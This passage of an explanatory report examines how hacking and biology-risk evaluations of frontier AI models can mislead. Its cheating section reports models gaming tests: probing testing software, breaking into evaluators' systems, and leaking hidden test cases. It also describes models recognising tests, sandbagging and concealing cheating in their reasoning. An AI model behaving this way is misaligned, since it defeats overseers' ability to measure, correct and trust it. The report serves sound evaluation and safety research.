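A test also becomes poor at separating models when their scores get close to the maximum, which testers call saturation. The effect follows from the S-shaped logistic curve that statisticians often use to relate ability to success:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On a hard test whose difficulty equals the model's ability, the model succeeds half the time, and one extra unit of ability raises its score from 50% to 73%. On an easy test where the model already scores 95%, the same extra unit raises its score only to 98%. Random error also shrinks near the top, but only by a little more than half, while the gain in score shrinks by almost nine-tenths. Two models that differ substantially in ability can therefore get almost the same score on an easy test.

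The real maximum may also be well below 100%, which would leave models less room to improve than it seems. On CyberGym, Mythos scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and it set the maximum at 95%. It suspected that even this was too high, because the instructions do not make clear that only the assigned flaw counts. Anthropic had reported that leading models crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks when any flaw counts.

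Assuming a maximum score of 95%, the 1.2-point gap between the two models corresponds to about 0.1 units of ability on the logistic scale, but if the true maximum were 85%, it would correspond to about 0.5 units. CyberGym therefore cannot show whether the models were nearly equal or clearly different.

OpenAI's own tests had a similar problem. GPT-5.5 saturated the company's professional-level capture-the-flag set. On its cyber ranges, the model passed 14 of 15 scenarios, but OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only one attempt in five would pass a scenario 97% of the time. This rule makes sense for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, since an attacker can also keep trying, but it hides most differences in reliability between strong models.

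Six of AISI's narrow tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI had set a fairly low token budget (a cap on how much text a model may read and write per attempt). AISI concluded that the latest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure.

### Two versions of Mythos

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can be much stronger. AISI wrote that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases." Its April results for Mythos came from an early checkpoint. After publishing them, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which finished both ranges.

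Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos to members of Project Glasswing on April 7, according to Epoch AI, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that partners received it. So the comparison AISI published on April 30 was between GPT-5.5 and a weaker Mythos than the one Anthropic had decided to restrict.

Axios and Schneier both relied on AISI's comparison when they judged the two models to be close. According to Epoch AI, people who saw little difference were often right about the early checkpoint, but the tests used to compare GPT-5.5 with the stronger version were mostly close to saturation. The use of an early checkpoint and nearly saturated tests made the models look more alike than they were.

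Anyone using a test result to judge a release decision therefore needs to know which version was tested. If an early checkpoint has a dangerous ability, the later version will probably have it too, but an early checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the later version lacks the ability. In April, AISI found that the Mythos checkpoint it tested could not complete "Cooling Tower", but the version already in use could.

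### Results on a harder test

ExploitGym separated the models more clearly. With the usual software defences switched off, Mythos exploited 157 of the 898 assigned flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. No model came close to the maximum, and chance affects results much less over 898 tasks than over 21.

The two leading models both exploited 91 of the same flaws. Mythos exploited another 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos did not. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference on this measure.

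The test conditions could still account for part of the gap. Mythos received extra written instructions, and each model used its own maker's software tools. Anthropic helped run the Mythos tests, and a single AI judge, based on Claude, scored them, while two judges scored most other models. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, the Claude judge twice counted an attack on the wrong flaw as a success. Correcting for that error rate would remove about five of Mythos' 157 successes, far too few to close the gap. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

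The models are much closer if attacks through other flaws also count. On that measure, Mythos captured the flag in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter count because it compares the models on the same problem. The looser count has some merit for judging danger, since a criminal doesn't care which flaw they exploit. On the looser count, Mythos leads by less than two percentage points, which could well be chance.

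GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos's 12. Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially important sign of advanced ability, because the memory layout is hard to predict and there are few ways to see what went wrong. But with the defences switched back on, Mythos repeated 45 of its attacks across all three kinds of software and GPT-5.5 repeated 21. Real targets usually have these defences, so this is the study's best evidence that Mythos has a lead that matters in practice. GPT-5.5 still did better on the kernel, by 8 to 3.

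The scores also depend on how long a model keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and the records show that it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unusable. A low score can therefore result from stopping early as well as from lack of skill.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to settle the argument in June by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score per model, the Cyber-ECI, named after its general Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch took published scores from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, university groups and others, and adjusted some of them for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 60 to 70% of the flaws it tests could lead to a full attack, so Epoch set that benchmark's maximum score at 65%.

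An index of this kind estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Success on a hard test therefore counts for more, and two models can be compared even if they took somewhat different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. CAISI uses a similar method, on a scale where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of it each new model was. The April version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13), meaning the earlier trend would have reached its score about 7 months later. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5). Since GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days after Mythos, the gap between their scores equals about three and a half months of progress on the earlier trend.

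Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits. Mythos does seem better, but "much" is stronger than the intervals support. The two models' intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the lead could be a good deal smaller than the central figures suggest. The overlap alone doesn't mean that the models could be equal, because both estimates depend on the same trend line and errors in the line would move them together.

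The result also depends heavily on a few tests. Epoch AI says much of Mythos' improvement came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves had exploited. The range figures come from few runs. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench, and Epoch AI took Mythos' score of 100% from a comment on an online post. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are more reliable, but they are not fully independent because both measure exploit building and use flaws in V8. The index provides little evidence about the ability to find unknown flaws, which was half of Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that ability.

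Some other possible weaknesses matter less. Epoch AI found that its results hardly changed for any ExploitGym maximum of 50% or more. It also had to leave out Mythos' success on "Cooling Tower" because AISI had not given an average number of steps, which disadvantages Mythos.

A good check is to compare the models on each test that both took. Raw percentages are hard to compare across easy and hard tests, so the table uses odds, which are successes divided by failures. An odds ratio above 1 favours Mythos. Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the published scores are comparable between developers. The security company XBOW tested how well models found flaws in web applications, and its figures come from a chart that The Decoder reproduced.

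| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | 0.9 | Early Mythos checkpoint, few tasks |
| CyberGym | 83% | 81.8% | 1.1 | Close to saturation |
| CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 26% | 1.2 | Small set of challenges |
| ExploitGym | 17.5% | 13.4% | 1.4 | Extra instructions for Mythos |
| XBOW's web test | About 92% | About 88% | About 1.5 | A private test, read from a chart |
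| "The Last Ones" | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | Ten runs of each model |

GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on only one test, which used the early checkpoint. Mythos did better on the others, mostly by a modest amount, and the one large ratio comes from ten runs of each model. The small difference on CyScenarioBench counts especially against a large lead, because that test is far from saturated. Overall, the table supports a real but moderate advantage for the version of Mythos that Anthropic restricted. Much of this evidence appeared only after both companies had made their decisions.

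The tests that separated the two models are already becoming less useful. By July 2026, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", and the two most reliable completed it in 6 and 7 out of ten runs. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. According to UK AISI and CAISI, however, they ran code of their choice through only about half of its 41 flaws. AISI is now building test ranges with active defenders, monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

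## How test conditions change a score

AISI lets models use far more tokens on some tests than on others. It stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on the short hacking tasks it uses to track progress over time, but allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. AISI acknowledges that the lower cap understates what current models can do. It keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the leading models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate their limits. Even on the ranges, it thinks recent models would probably do better with more than 100 million tokens.

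The budget, the software around the model, how testers treat cheating, and the target's defences can all change a score even when the model stays the same. Some of these conditions make a model look weaker than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

### Computing effort

A model attacking a network runs a command, reads the output, reasons about it and chooses the next command, then repeats the process within its token budget. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from the flag.

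*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, describes a March 2026 experiment on how much capability such caps hide ("inference" means running a model after it has been trained). AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests on models released up to November 2025. AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 passes through the loop. Newer models made better use of the higher limits than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

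Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Each further gain of that size would require doubling the budget again, which makes testing expensive when there are many tasks and several attempts at each. But a single attack is still cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. A test with a much lower limit can miss abilities that almost any criminal could afford to use.

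The experiment had too few runs to measure success rates precisely. AISI published a larger study in July 2026, summarised in *More compute, more capability*. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explains the design. On seven benchmarks, the researchers let each attempt run up to a high token cap and recorded the number of tokens at which it first succeeded. The share of attempts that had succeeded by a given token count is the score the model would have got with that budget, so one set of long runs gives scores for every budget up to the cap. The hacking tests were 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens and five attempts per task, and "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens.

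AISI expresses the hacking results as an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks the models attempted. The effect also appears without that extension, since one recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

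A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks because they need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to complete it. Tokens rose with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished the 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have scored zero for completed attacks under the 2.5-million-token cap.

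The token cap also affects comparisons between models. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 fell behind Mythos Preview on one of AISI's six longest narrow tasks. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved that task on every attempt as well. The two models differed on the six tasks only in how many tokens they needed.

A bigger computing budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, going beyond the usual budgets added only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points on two software benchmarks, whose usual budgets are already large, and 0.3 points on a set of medical questions. It added about 12 points on average on two sets of very hard mathematical and academic questions, with large differences between models. AISI thinks a bigger budget helps most where a model can check its own work. Hacking is one such task, because an attacker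 usually finds out at once whether a password or an exploit has worked. The hacking results therefore give little reason to assume that a low score on a written biology test would rise with a bigger budget.

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", the later checkpoint of Mythos levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average score that was still below the maximum, so the token cap probably did not limit its score on that range.

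A token budget can also go to one long attempt or be split among several short ones. When the same number of tokens was split among ten attempts, and a question counted as correct if any attempt was right, the average score on the academic questions rose from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics questions, the average rose by less than three points, and the three newest models did worse. To interpret a percentage, readers need to know how attempts were counted as well as the total budget.

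### Tools and prompting

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes writing good instructions, but much of it concerns the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and the results back to the model. A model also needs the scaffold to make use of a large token budget. Some models in the July study could take in only 200,000 tokens at a time, so the scaffold had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000. Without a method like this, a model would lose track of a long attack well before using 50 million tokens.

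*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which attackers improved a hacking agent by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget by changing how it worked. A tester who runs a model once with standard tools would miss that gain.

British government teams that used frontier models to look for flaws in code came to a similar view in June 2026. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that how the work was arranged mattered most, and the choice of model mattered less. The best results came from giving models narrow jobs in a structured process and having a human expert check anything important. With the right arrangement, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. This supports the argument, which Schneier also drew attention to, that withholding the strongest model does little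 against people who know how to use a weaker one. But scanning code is only the start of an attack, and the finding may not hold for the later steps, where Mythos and GPT-5.5 differed on the harder benchmarks.

AISI uses a simple scaffold and says this lowers success rates. This works well for tracking a trend, because the tools stay the same while the models change. To judge a release, a tester needs the best set-up a capable attacker would build, which may differ from model to model. A single published score can therefore rarely serve both purposes.

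AISI removes some artificial obstacles from its tests. In a hacking exercise that compared seven models on two cyber ranges, it gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' classifiers. Ordinary users don't get that combination. The scores therefore measure capability, and can't by themselves establish the risk that remains when a model is released publicly with its classifiers on.

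### Cheating

Low budgets and weak tools lower scores, but cheating can raise them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. For example, a model may search the internet for a published solution, attack a machine that is not the target, or probe the testing software for the answer. AISI used another AI model to flag such attempts in the records of its hacking tests, and found some by every model it checked. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

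The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between these rates and capability, and attributes much of the difference to training methods.

These rates count attempts at cheating, and the true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss some. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. This review makes the scores more trustworthy than unreviewed ones, but it needs to be thorough because GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint were only 2.8 points apart on AISI's expert tasks. If a quarter of GPT-5.5's cheating attempts had succeeded unnoticed, they would have accounted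 for the whole gap.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a much worse case when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, on software work. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

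| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

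The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on evidence from OpenAI, which also had the legal right under the confidentiality terms to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

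Cheating in a hacking test is harder to interpret than cheating in a programming test, because breaking into the machine that holds the answers is itself hacking. Such a break-in can show a dangerous ability that the task was not meant to measure, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the assigned task. It makes sense to leave these runs out of the score and report them separately.

### Models that recognise a test

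A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score leads to restrictions, so a model would have a reason to fail if its training had left it with aims that restrictions would obstruct. It would first have to recognise that it was being tested. The possibility of sandbagging mostly makes low scores less reliable, because a model cannot display an ability it lacks, except by cheating.

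Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. These cases make it unsafe to assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use, though neither is evidence that a model failed a test deliberately.

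Scores alone do not show whether a model is sandbagging, or failing deliberately. Opus 4.7 tended to stop early on ExploitGym, and its score looks the same as one caused by inability or sandbagging. An unexpected drop in score is on its own only weak evidence of sandbagging, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

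Testers have no settled method for detecting sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an "auditing game", an exercise to evaluate ten candidate methods. The results on cheating suggest that two of the easiest approaches, asking the model and reading its reasoning, would be unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sandbagging should be even harder to spot than cheating, because a model can do it by making a believable mistake, without taking any forbidden action.

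METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether a model has learned this, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

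### Undefended networks

AISI's first two ranges were undefended, and the model began inside the network, whereas a real attacker first has to get in. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it was inside. The tests did not show whether it could attack a well-defended network.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much a defender changes an AI attacker's success. They ran the attacker against simulated networks, first undefended and then with an AI defender that could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% across the networks without a defender, and from 0% to 55% with one. On a military-style network, the attacker captured 16 machines without the defender and none with it. The quality of the defence also mattered. When a smaller model defended a company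 network, it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real companies. On one platform the attacker had only an hour, and one defensive strategy gave the defender full control of every machine. Some of the researchers work for a company that supplied several of the networks, so they had a commercial interest in showing that undefended ranges are out of date. Still, the results give reason to doubt that success on an undefended range predicts success against an organisation that responds to the attack.

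On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, built with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulated research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software automatically blocks some attacks on individual machines. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The model started without login details for the company's systems and had to take control of the research network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

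This independently supports the distinction OpenAI made in September, when it classed Astra as Critical after placing GPT-5.6 at High. However, the result came three months after Astra's release, and no human or AI team responded to the attack during the test. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

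AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' ability, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the result. But the success rate isn't necessarily a minimum for real attacks, because defenders could lower it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token cap on AISI's trend suite. Under that cap, the model would almost certainly have failed on the same range. Small budgets can lower a score and missing defenders can raise it, but nobody has measured both effects well enough to assume that they cancel out.

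### What a score has to report

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends publishing a curve of success against computing effort, stating the rules for attempts and feedback, and comparing models over the same range of budgets. A test report used for a release decision should also say which checkpoint was tested, whether the company will release that checkpoint, which safeguards were off, and which tools and internet access the model had. It should give the number of runs, including any that broke down, and the score under each reasonable way of handling cheating. If the test used a cyber range, the report should also describe the model's starting access and the range's defences.

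Which missing details matter most depends on what the developer wants to conclude. To argue that a model is below a threshold, the developer has to show that larger budgets had stopped raising the success rate, that the test used tools as good as a serious attacker's, and that someone had read the failed runs for signs that the model gave up early or failed deliberately. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose by checking whether larger budgets still let a model complete harder tasks. To argue that a high score calls for a restriction, the developer has to rule out cheating and explain which real targets resemble the test. A developer may reasonably restrict a model before it has all this evidence, since a restriction is easier to reverse than the harm from a release.

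## Trials of how much a model helps people

A hacking attack happens entirely on computers, so a model can attempt all of it alone. Making a biological weapon takes hands, equipment and weeks of laboratory work, and the danger depends on how much better a person does with the model's help. Researchers measure this in an uplift trial. They randomly give some people a model, leave the others with ordinary resources such as the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results:

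uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, and a large gap between them probably comes from the model.

Most biology tests are sets of questions that a model answers alone. A high score means that the model has useful knowledge, but a novice would also have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work. The companies' thresholds concern how much a model helps people. Anthropic's, for example, refers to a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training. An uplift trial, which tests how much a model helps people with a task, comes much closer to measuring this than a quiz does, although the task is a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

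### The laboratory trial

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI models, but no laboratory training beyond safety.

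The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance (the share of participants who completed all three core tasks), so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

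The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the models may have made no difference. A threefold improvement per task is unlikely, however, for novices like these using mid-2025 models. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than a planned one, though other versions of the calculation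 gave similar overall estimates.

The individual steps showed more signs of help. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, even on a test that looked only for a benefit. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, but it fits a modest benefit better than none.

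### Why the question scores were misleading

Models' scores on question-based tests from the same period had suggested a much larger effect. According to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors, OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of people without them.

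One explanation is that novices could not tell good advice from bad. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, another of the authors, describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the model group never gave the model an image to examine. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell task, which counts against low use as the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

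Some people took the result as evidence that practical skill, which text cannot teach, protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that the models' mistakes were also to blame. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, they studied a planning step that needs no laboratory skill. In the original data, 56 people in the model group appeared to have got this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. This raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

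This weakens the case for relying on practical skill as a barrier. It doesn't mean that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice, because the people who planned correctly may have been more able to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices without a model managed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard.

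### Trials on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect in a trial without a laboratory. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer ("in silico") for up to 13 hours, and models made them about four times as accurate. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the share of correct answers rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most of the problems wrong.

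The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28% and the latest models alone 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices' answers evidently lacked much of the information the models could provide. An uplift trial can therefore understate what people will achieve once they learn to use a model well or trust it more.

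RAND used the same method to study hacking in a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half of the 157 participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest attacks, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates for complete attacks were mostly not statistically significant. Half of the participants with models had requests refused, so the trial measured how much the models helped with safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues had come closer to measuring the models' full capability.

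AISI's tests of models acting alone soon made this evidence outdated. A few months after the trial ended, Mythos Preview was completing a whole simulated attack without human help. A trial of how much a model helps novices with hacking may miss most of the danger if they can leave the work to the model.

### The developers' own trials

Anthropic ran a small trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

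*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier studies that lists an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An earlier Anthropic trial, with 30 experts and Claude 3, found no significant uplift. The 2025 ratios don't measure chances of success, because a plan can earn two and a half times as many marks and still fail. The groups were also so small that a few unusually good or bad plans could account for much of the difference between the two models.

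In 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by asking biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a virology protocol. It then counted the critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the work. According to *Section 2*, part of an online digest of the model's system card, people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos. Nobody produced a complete protocol. All three models seem to have helped a good deal, but people did worse with the newer Opus than with the older one, so differences of about one failure between models probably don't mean much.

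Expert red-teaming is a looser method, in which specialists question the model at length and judge how much it would help someone. Another page of the digest, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that specialists gave Mythos a median rating of 2 out of 4 ("force multiplier") and that none gave it the top rating. Specialists can spot subtle errors that a marking scheme would miss, but they have to imagine how someone would have done without the model, which an uplift trial measures directly.

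### Acting without proof

None of these results clearly placed a model above or below a threshold for biological weapons. Until results are clearer, a company's decision to restrict a model depends on whether it requires proof of danger before restricting it or proof of safety before leaving it unrestricted. Suppose a trial gives an interval for uplift from L to U, and the company's threshold is T. A company that requires proof of danger restricts the model only if L is above T, while one that requires proof of safety restricts it whenever U is above T.

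The pooled interval from the laboratory trial, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a threshold of 2, chosen here only as an example. With these data, a company that waits for proof of danger before adding protection would add none, while a company that adds protection unless it has proof of safety would add it. A small trial gives a wide interval, which makes a release easier under the first rule and harder under the second.

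Precautionary classification means treating a model as over a threshold because tests could not show that it was under. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections for models that reached a threshold and, as Anthropic explained at the time, for those it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with stronger security against theft and with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It reserved the right to remove these protections if further tests showed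 they were unnecessary. Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. The company treated the product as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A member of staff quoted by Fortune believed that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI added safeguards, including systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. It later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification.

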